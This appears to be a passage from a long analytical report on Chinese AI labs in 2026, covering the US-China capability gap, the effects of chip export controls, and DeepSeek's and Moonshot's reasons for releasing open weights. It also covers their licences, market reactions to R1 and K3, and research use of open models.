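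Version 5 of the Intelligence Index changed the kinds of work it tests as well as how much of the test material is secret. The new tests include scientific research by agents and a private coding test graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. K3.1 Pro may have fallen nine points because Moonshot had tuned it to the old public tests or because it is weaker at the new kinds of work, but the published totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

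### Did the gap widen after Kimi K3?

When Moonshot announced K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted its results with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute made a similar case in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Moonshot acknowledged at launch that K3's overall performance trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A preliminary, unofficial calculation put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models on Epoch AI's index, according to *On Kimi K3*. K3 was therefore probably a normal step forward for Chinese labs, and the gap had not disappeared.

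By the autumn, the common view was that the gap had widened again. The rise from 3 points to 12 on the Intelligence Index is poor evidence for this, because both figures compare the same models. The further rise to about 16 is better evidence, because it happened within version 5 of the index. The gap grew over those three weeks because OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models and Moonshot did not.

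The gap did not widen when measured in days. K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than K3 had been, and even on 3 December it was only about as far behind as K3 had been at release.

The two measures disagree partly because the frontier was moving faster. On the Progress Index, Fable 5 had reached about 323 points by 9 June and Fable 5.1 about 337 by 1 September, a gain of 14 points in 84 days. By 3 December the leader, Fable 5.2, had 368, a gain of 31 points in 93 days. A three-month lag therefore meant about twice as large a difference in ability in December as in the summer.

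The difference in points matters more to users comparing today's models, and by that measure the gap grew in November. It is too early to call this a trend, since a single strong release from Moonshot, DeepSeek or Zhipu could reverse it. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a forecast that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. A lag that long would be a clear change.

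### Does efficiency make up for missing chips?

Some critics think the controls backfired. After R1's release in January 2025, John Villasenor argued for Brookings, a Washington think tank, that the chip limits had pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. The strongest version of this argument is that the new methods saved more compute than the controls took away. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, and others replied that more efficient methods make chips more valuable but don't replace them. If a method doubles what each chip can do, the lab with more chips gains more from it, and American labs can read DeepSeek's papers too.

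A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Treat a lab's effective compute as its chip time multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and suppose ability depends only on that. Then

lag in years = log(leader's effective compute ÷ follower's) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose the leader has four times as much chip time as the follower, and effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold each year. With equally good methods, the follower is log 4 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.6 years behind, or about seven months. If the follower doubles its efficiency, the lag halves to 3.6 months. Once the leader adopts the same method, the lag returns to about seven months.

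A shortage of chips can therefore close the gap only if the follower withholds its methods or keeps finding new ones faster than the leader does. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of theirs. This model of the gap leaves out data, talent and distillation, all of which could shorten the lag without a change in compute.

The labs' demand for chips has not weakened, which suggests that they have not learned to manage with few chips under the controls. Moonshot reportedly rented Blackwell chips abroad to build a much larger model, and DeepSeek plans a very large order from Huawei. Both companies are using their efficient methods to get more out of a larger supply, as Heim's side would predict.

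As critics say, some of the engineering, such as DeepSeek's ways of coping with the H800's slow links, was a response to the controls. But V3's largest saving came from its mixture-of-experts design, which Google had worked on for years with no shortage of chips. American labs also have good reason to cut costs, so they would probably have adopted many of these methods anyway.

There is also little sign that Chinese models are now far more efficient for the same quality of work. Taboga reports that running the whole Intelligence Index cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. K3 was cheaper, but it scored lower than both and wrote about twice as many tokens as the median model. These figures are based on prices, so they also reflect each company's profit margin.

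The size of the gap is weaker evidence about the controls' effect than both sides suggest. *Where Are They Now* argues that the controls have not created a significant gap between frontier models, and cites a Stanford estimate that the American lead had shrunk to 2.7% by March 2026. But a small difference in scores can correspond to a lag of many months, particularly when the models are close to the maximum score on a test. Even if the gap is small, the controls may have had an effect, because without them the Chinese labs might have been level or ahead.

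### Signs that compute limits the labs

The labs' own statements suggest that they are short of chips. DeepSeek and its founder have complained about the embargo. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen, said that serving customers used up most of the company's computing resources. Labs have some reason to exaggerate a shortage, since it makes weaker results look more impressive, but they also have reason to reassure investors and customers, so these admissions are still some evidence of a shortage.

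Moonshot's behaviour in July 2026 is stronger evidence. Soon after it launched K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its serving capacity. A start-up would not normally turn away paying customers in the week of its most successful launch if it could easily get more chips. K3 was also slow, at 33 tokens per second, less than half the speed of Fable 5. K3.1 Pro, which has the same number of parameters, ran at 77 tokens per second in October, so size doesn't fully explain K3's slowness. Overloaded servers, unfinished software or both may have contributed.

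American companies also run short of capacity after popular launches, so a pause alone does not prove that export controls caused it. Brookings attributes the Chinese labs' shortage to both the controls and a lack of capital, particularly at start-ups. Even Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. Without the controls, Moonshot could buy better chips, but it could not afford as many as its largest American rivals.

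Supporters of the controls attribute the American lead mostly to compute. Anthropic, which would benefit from stricter controls on its competitors, argues that Chinese labs have excellent researchers but are limited by compute, and that they stay close through loopholes and distillation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from another Washington think tank, describes a "large and growing deficit in computing power". Critics dispute the shortage's effect on the models more than the shortage itself.

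Fedasiuk agrees with parts of both arguments. He thinks China has caught up at the frontier, but that the controls slow the expansion of Chinese AI by limiting computing power. Both could be true if a lab had enough chips to train one excellent model but too few to serve everyone who wanted to use it. The pause at Moonshot fits this well. But serving customers also limits development, because it uses chips that the lab could otherwise use for experiments and training.

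### How long the controls take to have an effect

A new export rule rarely affects models immediately. Labs keep the chips they already have, buy more before a rule takes effect, and take months to train and release a model. DeepSeek released its V3 model 14 months after the United States banned the H800 chips it was trained on. Chinese stockpiles of high-bandwidth memory also delayed the effect of the December 2024 restrictions.

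R1 was a poor test of the controls, although many people treated it as one in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained it on legally bought H800s, before the later rules could have much effect. R1's gains over V3 also came from reinforcement learning that took little chip time. A lab with few chips can catch up quickly when progress comes from a new technique that needs little compute, but it is at a greater disadvantage when progress depends on larger base models or thousands of compute-heavy experiments.

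K3 and K3.1 Pro also provide little evidence about the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad, because Moonshot announced both models before the rule took effect. The rule's effects should be clearest in base models that labs start training in 2027.

There may be some earlier signs. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) summarises a late November report that American limits on computing could push Zhipu's GLM-5.5 into 2027 and leave 12 months or more between Moonshot's releases. Zhipu's management still expected GLM-5.5 in December. A long wait for Moonshot's next base model would be weak evidence that the new rule had slowed it, since a year passed between K2 and K3 without the rule.

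### Why nobody can measure the effect directly

To measure how much the controls slowed the labs, researchers would need to know how the same labs would have done with free access to chips. They have no close comparison, because all the large Chinese labs face the controls. Comparing the labs' progress before and after the first rule, in October 2022, would not isolate the effect of the controls either, because ChatGPT appeared less than two months later and changed how much companies spent on language models.

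American labs that publish weights are a possible comparison, since they can buy any chip they can afford. The best American open model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 against 337 for Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which put it about three months behind. Plentiful chips are therefore not enough to produce a leading model. Chips could still matter a lot, because Amazon may have given Ergo only a small share of its compute, and Moonshot might have done much better with Amazon's supply.

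Chinese labs also got a good deal of the compute that the controls were meant to deny them, through smuggled and rented chips. The present gap therefore reflects the controls as they worked in practice, and stricter enforcement could have had a larger effect. In January 2026, China's government told customs agents to block Nvidia's H200, which the United States had just agreed to sell, so any slowdown caused by the lack of H200s is partly a result of China's own policy.

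If late or weak Chinese models make the gap much wider in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the limits on rented chips were responsible. The limits took effect just as American companies and the US government were trying harder to stop distillation, and as DeepSeek was preparing to train on Huawei chips for the first time since its failure in 2025.

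## Why do the labs give their weights away, and what are they aiming for?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says that he wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, and that openness is part of the company's purpose. Moonshot opened its models after a closed one attracted little interest. Open release also helps both companies commercially by bringing them users, recruits and serving capacity that they would struggle to get otherwise.

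### What the founders have said

Liang ran a hedge fund, High-Flyer, before he started DeepSeek in 2023. He explained the move that May in an interview with 暗涌Waves, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), saying that the new company's models had no direct connection with finance and that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next.

In 2024 Liang Wenfeng defended open release as "a cultural practice, rather than a business practice" that gives a company soft power, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. He argued that OpenAI could not keep others from catching up even if its models stayed closed, and promised that DeepSeek would not close its own.

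Liang's fullest statement comes from a four-hour online meeting with investors during DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, which closed in June 2026. A transcript leaked in July. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had suspended its next round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the leak. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript when that article appeared, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. But Bloomberg had separately reported that Liang promised investors to keep developing open models, and that DeepSeek's managers put research ahead of short-term sales. The transcript's main points are therefore probably genuine, though individual figures and phrases could be wrong.

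In the Chinese transcript, Liang describes the route to AGI as a staircase, with step-by-step reasoning as the stair for 2025 and agents as the one for 2026. The next is continual learning, which would let a model learn a job over a couple of months, as a new employee does. After that, he expects models to develop their own successors and, later, to control robots. The dangers of AGI never came up, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

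Liang argues that giving up some profit through open weights and low prices improves DeepSeek's chances of reaching AGI. AI could eventually account for a tenth or more of the economy, he says, and nobody could keep all of that. A company that wanted 5% of the world's output would lose to one content with 1%, which would lose to one content with 0.1%, and so on until the share was too small to live on. Nvidia is an exception to this theory, having kept very high margins for years because its rivals could not match its products at any price.

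Liang told investors that computing power was the only real gap between DeepSeek and the American labs. DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalents", presumably chips like the H100, and most had arrived in the previous month or two. SemiAnalysis's earlier estimate of 50,000 included much slower H20s and chips shared with High-Flyer. Liang believed that the largest American models had about 800 billion active parameters. To train one that size, he said, DeepSeek would need 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting the chips needed for research. He hoped to spend the new money on chips as fast as he could buy them at a reasonable price.

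Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, used to argue against open release. In a 2024 interview with Tencent News, he said closed models would win because they would attract talent and money, and that a company with a leading model would probably have no good reason to open it. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. The response to it was so poor that the company decided to open later models, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*.

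Moonshot has since given both idealistic and self-interested reasons for releasing its weights. After the release of K2 in July 2025, the Moonshot engineer Justin Wong wrote that the company wanted recognition and help from outside developers, and that publishing a model forced it to meet a higher technical standard. When Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights a year later, it said it wanted to make large models easier to run and build on. Yang's earlier view suggests that openness is a strategy Moonshot could drop if it took the lead.

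### Ownership, fundraising and listings

Liang once summed up DeepSeek's approach as "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", according to a Chinese article that Sinocism (2026) translated. The company has since abandoned all three positions. Its first round raised just over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. A second round of about 100 billion yuan followed in October, nearly double the original target according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

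Liang has kept control so far. Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, reported that his own investment was meant to let him keep steering the company. The published figures give a rough idea of who owns what. Outsiders put about 30 billion yuan into a company worth some 400 billion after the first round, which would give them about 7.5%. The second round valued DeepSeek at about 500 billion yuan before the new money, so its investors would get

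100 ÷ (500 + 100) ≈ 17%

Outsiders would hold about 23% after dilution of the earlier stakes, and Liang, High-Flyer and the staff would hold the rest. This assumes ordinary shares, and voting rights could differ.

Raising money is consistent with Liang still pursuing AGI, since he needs chips to do so. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed DeepSeek and prompted the first funding round. In the transcript, Liang gave another reason: he called keeping the team together the company's only core interest, and said the fundraising had greatly reduced the risk of departures because staff now held valuable share options.

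A stock market listing would be a bigger change. 孔 (2026) wrote in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* that DeepSeek planned to file for a listing in Shanghai by the end of 2026 and to start trading in 2027. In September it hired a finance chief, Yan Wentao, from the investment firm Hillhouse. Moonshot, recently valued at about $50 billion, plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, although Yang told staff at the end of 2025 that it was in no hurry. Zhipu and MiniMax already trade in Hong Kong and are preparing second listings in mainland China.

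In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), an English translation of the questions and answers, Liang said DeepSeek could both do research and meet shareholders' demands. He described API sales as a fallback. If technical progress stopped, he said, DeepSeek would put everything into selling access to its models, and that would be enough to support a listed company. He also estimated that about $1 billion a year from AI services would cover all its costs. The Information put DeepSeek's annualised revenue at $400 million or more, so the company probably still depends on investors' money.

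DeepSeek's staffing fits a research lab better than a sales company. It recruits mainly new graduates and doctoral students, who spend up to half their time on shared projects such as V4 and the rest on ideas they choose themselves. Liang told investors that its API business had no sales staff or customer service. These are all his descriptions, but a company trying to maximise revenue would be unlikely to present a lack of sales staff to investors as a strength.

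### What the labs keep to themselves

The labs release almost none of their training data. Liang told investors that data was worth nearly half of a model. He also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, because the company could not afford to buy as many good examples as American labs could. A rival can copy DeepSeek's published design in weeks, but it would have to repeat much of the labelling.

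DeepSeek otherwise shares more than most labs. Liang said the company kept no better version of its published models for its own customers. He offered to help competitors, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, reproduce its results. DeepSeek later released its serving software, DeepInfer.

Other labs have become more selective. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max but published a far smaller model, and Zhipu has delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.4 for safety work. BestHub, a Chinese technology site, reported that MiniMax's licence for its M2.7 model requires written permission for commercial use. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of the largest Chinese AI developers, keeps its leading models closed. Liang said he could not see what ByteDance gained from this.

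### How DeepSeek can sell a model that others can copy

If anyone can run DeepSeek's models, another company could offer the same service for less. Liang's answer is that DeepSeek charges too little for this to be worthwhile. According to the transcript, it sets its prices so that a new server earns back its purchase price in about ten months. If the server lasts five years, it will bring in

60 months ÷ 10 months = 6

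times what it cost, which matches the "six times" profit that Liang mentioned. The calculation leaves out electricity and staff, and assumes that prices stay the same for five years, which is very unlikely.

An older figure is close to this. In February 2025 DeepSeek published an analysis of its service, cited by ChinaTalk, that put revenue at $562,027 a day and the profit margin at 545%, meaning revenue was about 6.5 times the cost of the chip time. That revenue was theoretical because DeepSeek counted free and discounted use at full price.

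Suppose DeepSeek spends $1 to process some text and charges $6. A less efficient host that spends $5 on the same work has little to gain from competing. If DeepSeek charged $100, that host could charge $20 and make a large profit. Open weights therefore limit DeepSeek's prices, but it loses little as long as it is content to charge six times its cost.

This protection works only if other hosts have much higher costs. Liang thought Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were probably several times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek gave away part of this advantage, which he had described to investors, when it published DeepInfer, which should help the other hosts catch up. He did say he wanted other companies to run the models successfully, and was worried only that they would do it badly.

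Liang also admitted that DeepSeek could charge more. He said customers would use about as much at double the current price, so revenue would nearly double. He recalled staff cheering in the company chat when he cut one model's price by three-quarters. If he is right about demand, DeepSeek is giving up hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and public shareholders may be less willing than Liang to accept that.

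### Users, recruits and borrowed capacity

Many foreign companies would not send confidential documents to a server that a Chinese company controls. Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with state intelligence, as Taboga notes in a study of how markets reacted to R1 and K3. A foreign company that downloads the weights can run the model on its own machines and send nothing to China. It still has to trust the model, but open weights remove one of the main objections to using it.

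Giving weights away also advertises a lab. According to Interconnected, almost nobody in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers began to find that its open models were good and cheap for coding. K3 put the company on the front page of the *New York Times*.

Labs compete hard for researchers, who generally like to publish. Liang said in 2024 that solving the hardest problems attracts the best people. He told investors in 2026 that without DeepSeek's vision, which for him includes openness, he could not hold the organisation together. DeepSeek can't offer its researchers as many chips as an American lab, so the chance to see the whole field use their work may matter more.

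Outside developers also improve the models at their own expense. Wong noted that within a day of K2's release, developers had adapted it to run on Apple computers and compressed its weights to four bits. Moonshot published FlashKDA alongside the K3 weights. This program for the model's unusual attention layers makes prompt processing about 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast on Nvidia's H20. Yandex has since built its own model with the same kind of attention. As more developers use a design, they write more software for it, which Moonshot can also use.

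The chip shortage gives Moonshot another reason to release its weights. It had to stop taking new subscribers soon after launching K3, so if the model had been closed, many would-be customers would have been unable to use it. Once the weights were out, companies with spare chips could serve those customers. Under an ordinary open licence, Moonshot would have earned nothing from that.

### DeepSeek's licence and Moonshot's

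Since R1, DeepSeek has released its models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot used the same licence for K2 but added a condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Stef asked the Open Source Initiative's mailing list for opinions on the clause because some people considered it incompatible with the definition of open source. The Kimi K3 licence keeps the naming rule and adds a much stronger condition for companies that offer "Model as a Service", its term for letting others send their own requests to a model or train it further.

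| Use | DeepSeek (MIT) | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model inside a company | Free | Free |
| Selling an app with the model built in | Free | Free for most companies |
| The same, with over 100 million monthly users | Free | Free, but must display "Kimi K3" |
| Selling access to the model, group revenue up to $20 million a year | Free | Free |
| Selling access to the model, group revenue above $20 million a year | Free | Needs an agreement with Moonshot |

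The $20 million limit counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to K3. Interconnected points out that nearly every cloud provider that resells models earns more than that. A provider above the limit also needs an agreement before it uses K3 in any other commercial product. The licence exempts internal use, as well as customers who get K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

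These terms would very probably not meet the usual definition of open-source software, which forbids discrimination against particular users or kinds of business. Moonshot probably has more reason than DeepSeek to restrict other hosts, because its higher price leaves them more room to undercut it. At launch, K3's output tokens cost nearly four times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's at peak hours, although K3 uses only about twice as many active parameters.

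Interconnected expects Moonshot to get a share of the hosts' revenue. The agreements could also make the company easier to regulate. An American cloud provider can download a file without dealing with Moonshot, but signing a contract with the company is a transaction, which US officials can block more easily than a download.

### How share prices reacted to R1 and K3

Free models can hurt rivals that sell access to similar ones. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared the market reactions to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. He measured the change in share prices from the close on 24 January 2025 to the close on 27 January, one trading day later, and from the close on 15 July 2026 to the close on 17 July, two trading days later.

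| | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |

The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies' shares fell most. Taboga's explanation is that R1 suggested a lab could train a leading model cheaply. The world might then need fewer chips, so investors sold Nvidia. K3 suggested no such saving because it was priced much like its American competitors. It did add strong competition to the same market, which was bad for Zhipu and MiniMax because they sell little besides models. Alibaba and Tencent, which fell by 1.3%, have other businesses that can profit from cheap AI.

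The study can't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga did not adjust the returns for any of this and calls them descriptive. He also chose the windows partly from what market commentators said at the time, which makes a large reaction easier to find. If other news was pushing prices up, however, the effect of the releases could have been larger than the figures.

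The results are also weak evidence about the effect of openness itself. Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights but did so only ten days after the second window closed. An equally good closed model at the same price might have hurt Zhipu just as much.

Longer-run data fit the idea that open models take business from some companies without shrinking the market. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, the share of use going to closed models from the four largest American labs fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Use of those models still grew nearly fortyfold, because the whole market grew more than a hundredfold. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the American labs have probably lost a smaller share of business elsewhere.

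Taboga compares this with the spread of free software in the 1990s, when companies such as Oracle and Microsoft learned to profit from products and services around it. By this logic, Alibaba should gain from giving models away because the people who use them rent computers from its cloud. Its decision not to release the weights of Qwen4-Max suggests it now expects to earn more by offering its best model only on its own cloud.

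### How far the Chinese government is involved

China supports its AI companies with state-backed investment funds, public data centres and vouchers that reduce the cost of computing, data and model services. The national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 also encourages open-source AI. Taboga warns that none of this proves that subsidies explain a particular model's low price, since good engineering and commercial strategy can also lower prices.

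The Chinese government may favor open release for several reasons. Foreign developers who build on Chinese models make China's technology more influential, and models tuned for Huawei's chips help a Chinese supplier. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued in March 2026 that wide use of open models in Chinese industry also produces data from real work, which can improve later models.

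That argument is weaker when a company runs downloaded weights on its own machines, because the lab that made them gets data only from its own service or from customers who agree to share it. DeepSeek does have partners who share data, and some of V4.1-Flash's training tasks came from work sessions they supplied. Manufacturers can also use their own records to train specialised models, so China's economy could benefit even if the data never reached DeepSeek or Moonshot.

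There is little public evidence that officials direct the releases. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, but that was only about 2% of the money raised and would buy roughly 0.25% of the company. Earlier reports had expected a larger state fund to lead the round, but it did not. Liang told investors that the government would not give him "a single cent". ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, because the Communist Party has far more power over a private lab than its shareholding would suggest.

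The labs' varied decisions are better evidence of whether the government directs them. In the second half of 2026, DeepSeek published its weights under the MIT licence, Moonshot restricted commercial hosts, Alibaba closed its flagship model and ByteDance stayed closed. A government order to open or close models would probably have produced more uniform results. Beijing has already intervened over chips, by pressing DeepSeek to use Huawei's and blocking imports of Nvidia's. It could also intervene over weights, and its draft export rules may make that easier.

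### Could DeepSeek keep its promise if it got close to AGI?

Liang was less definite about keeping DeepSeek's models open in 2026 than in 2024. He told investors that the company would continue to publish models and that its strongest would probably be open too. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reported the same statement, citing the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

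His commercial argument depends on many labs having similar models, so that none can charge a hundred times its costs and DeepSeek gives up little by publishing its weights. If DeepSeek built a system far ahead of everyone else's, it could charge that much by keeping the weights closed, and Yang's 2024 reasoning would apply. The reason to keep them closed would be stronger still for a model that could improve itself, which Liang expects to come after continual learning, because publishing it would give every rival with enough chips the same advantage.

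OpenAI faced a milder version of this choice. When it was founded in 2015, it promised to share its work widely, but by 2020 it was selling access to GPT-3 without releasing the weights. It needed a lot of outside money to pay for computing power, as DeepSeek does now.

In the transcript, Liang says he looks for a consensus among staff before he pushes for anything, and that his influence depends on it. DeepSeek's researchers could therefore make it hard to close the weights, especially if many of them joined because of the company's openness and Liang regards keeping them as its only core interest. But they also own stock options that would be worth more if the company earned more. Liang has by far the most formal authority, and his reported promises to investors do not appear to be legally binding.

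A change of policy would mainly affect future models, because the MIT licence has no expiry date and people who have downloaded V4.1-Flash can keep using and sharing it.

Since 3 December 2026, DeepSeek has required separate approval for publishing weights, which makes it easier to withhold some of them. A delay of a few weeks would mean little, since K3's weights came out eleven days after its launch and a lab may need time for safety work. A stronger sign would be if DeepSeek sold its best model for several months and published only smaller ones, as Alibaba has begun to do, or if it adopted a licence like K3's. A large price rise would be an earlier warning, because it would give DeepSeek a reason to keep other companies from hosting its models. Its listing documents should also help, since a company that lists in Shanghai has to disclose who controls it and how it expects to make money.

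## Does the public benefit from open release?

Open release has put more downward pressure on prices, given researchers models they can study and keep, and let companies use AI without sending their data to its developer. The benefits are uneven because almost anyone with a good computer can run a small model, but few organisations own the hardware needed for the largest ones. The labs also withhold their training data, and any political censorship they train into a model remains in the version people download.

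### How widely people use Chinese open models

Hugging Face, the main site for publishing model weights, counts downloads and records which models developers made by further training existing ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combines these records for about 1,500 open language models with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
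| Total downloads of Chinese models | 97 million (March 2025) | 1.15 billion (March 2026) |
| Total downloads of American models | 177 million (March 2025) | 723 million (March 2026) |
| Chinese share of new derived models | 10% (November 2023) | 70% (February 2026) |
| Chinese share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter | 2.8% (14 months earlier) | 72.7% (January 2026) |

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a 2025 brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues for Stanford University's AI institute (HAI) and DigiChina project, reported a much narrower lead. Chinese developers had 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. That count covers an earlier period and a wider range of models.

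Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same model each night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads, and automated requests probably inflate their numbers most. The counts also exclude downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

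Alibaba's Qwen family makes up about 82% of the Chinese total, largely because of its small models. DeepSeek and Moonshot contribute far less. When Lambert and Brand compared models of similar size at the same age, two American models, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had far fewer than expected.

OpenRouter measures use more directly, because it counts the tokens that models process. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu held its top five places, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter's rankings don't represent the whole market, since its customers can switch models easily.

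Information about governments and companies is patchier. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a report that at least 72 local government agencies in China had adopted versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, and Alibaba names HP and AstraZeneca as clients. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no mention of Qwen or DeepSeek in patents in the United States, although researchers at American companies discuss the models in their papers. Companies may be using Chinese models but not want to say so in a legal document.

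### Lower prices and wider access

In June 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro and Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5, as Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. This 14-fold difference overstates a customer's savings on a typical agent task, where most of the tokens are cached input. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists lower prices per million tokens for Anthropic's November model: $0.20 for cached input, $8 for new input and $40 for output.

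At those rates, the hypothetical coding job from the earlier price comparison, with 4.5 million cached tokens, 176,000 new ones and 40,000 of output, would cost about $3.91, compared with $2.49 on Kimi K3 at launch prices and $0.59 on V4-Pro at September's peak prices. K3 was only about a third cheaper, and the saving would shrink if K3 wrote more tokens for the same job. The comparison leaves out any charge for storing the cache.

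Competition between hosts limits what a lab can charge for an open model, but closed models have become much cheaper too. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The cheaper model in that comparison, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, is closed. Better engineering and ordinary competition would therefore have lowered prices considerably without open release.

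The case for wider access is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China or Hong Kong, and many organisations in poorer countries can't afford the best closed models. For these users, a free model that is a few months behind may be good enough.

### Research and independent audit

A researcher who has a model's weights can keep a fixed copy, repeat an experiment years later and examine what happens inside the network. The developer of a closed model can change or retire the version a study used. DeepSeek has moved V4-Pro customers on its own service to a newer model, but researchers can still run V4-Pro from the published weights.

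Scientists increasingly use open models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that reported using language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Dunivin trained software to separate the models used in each paper's research from those only mentioned. Among papers that relied on one family of models, GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. By then, 44.0% used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen.

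Cost, language and availability probably influenced many scientists' choice of open models, so this growth doesn't show that they value openness for its own sake. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. The use of other open models was slightly lower at Chinese institutions, at 15.0% against 18.5%. Work done with an open model is still easier to repeat, whatever the reason for choosing it.

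Jin and colleagues concluded instead that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at similar rates. Dunivin's figures are probably a better guide to which models researchers run, because they exclude passing mentions.

Outsiders can't fully audit a model from its weights alone. Without the training data, they can't properly check whether the model was trained on the answers to a test, which copyrighted works it learned from, or which examples caused a particular bias.

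### How published methods spread

The labs' technical reports help even developers who never download the weights. The American start-up Arcee used DeepSeek's arrangement of small experts and a shared expert in its Trinity models, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Arcee also used DeepSeek's bias adjustments to spread work evenly across the experts.

Arcee's largest model became unstable early in training. The company suspected that the biases could never settle because each one had to keep moving up or down by the same amount. It replaced the fixed steps with smoother ones that also take account of recent updates, so random movements tend to cancel out. Because DeepSeek had published its method, Arcee could start from something that worked and improve it.

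Nvidia has also benefited from the work of DeepSeek, a lab that can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips. Brand and Lambert write that the training recipes for Nvidia's Nemotron models have long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models. Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also cites DeepSeek's paper on balancing experts.

Yandex tested the Chinese designs before adopting them. In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, it replaced Gated DeltaNet, the attention mechanism in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, with Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention. The loss fell by about 0.02, and scores rose by 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics and by 5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Attention Residuals, also from Moonshot, lowered the loss by about 0.017. These results are independent evidence for both Moonshot designs, because Yandex had no stake in Moonshot's claims.

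*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* also shows how much work developers still have to do themselves. Yandex trained four versions of its model on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one group of changes at a time.

| Version | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe, with Alibaba's Qwen3-Next design | 63.03 | |
| New training data | 66.95 | +3.92 |
| New design, including Moonshot's two methods | 68.61 | +1.66 |
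| New training settings | 69.12 | +0.51 |

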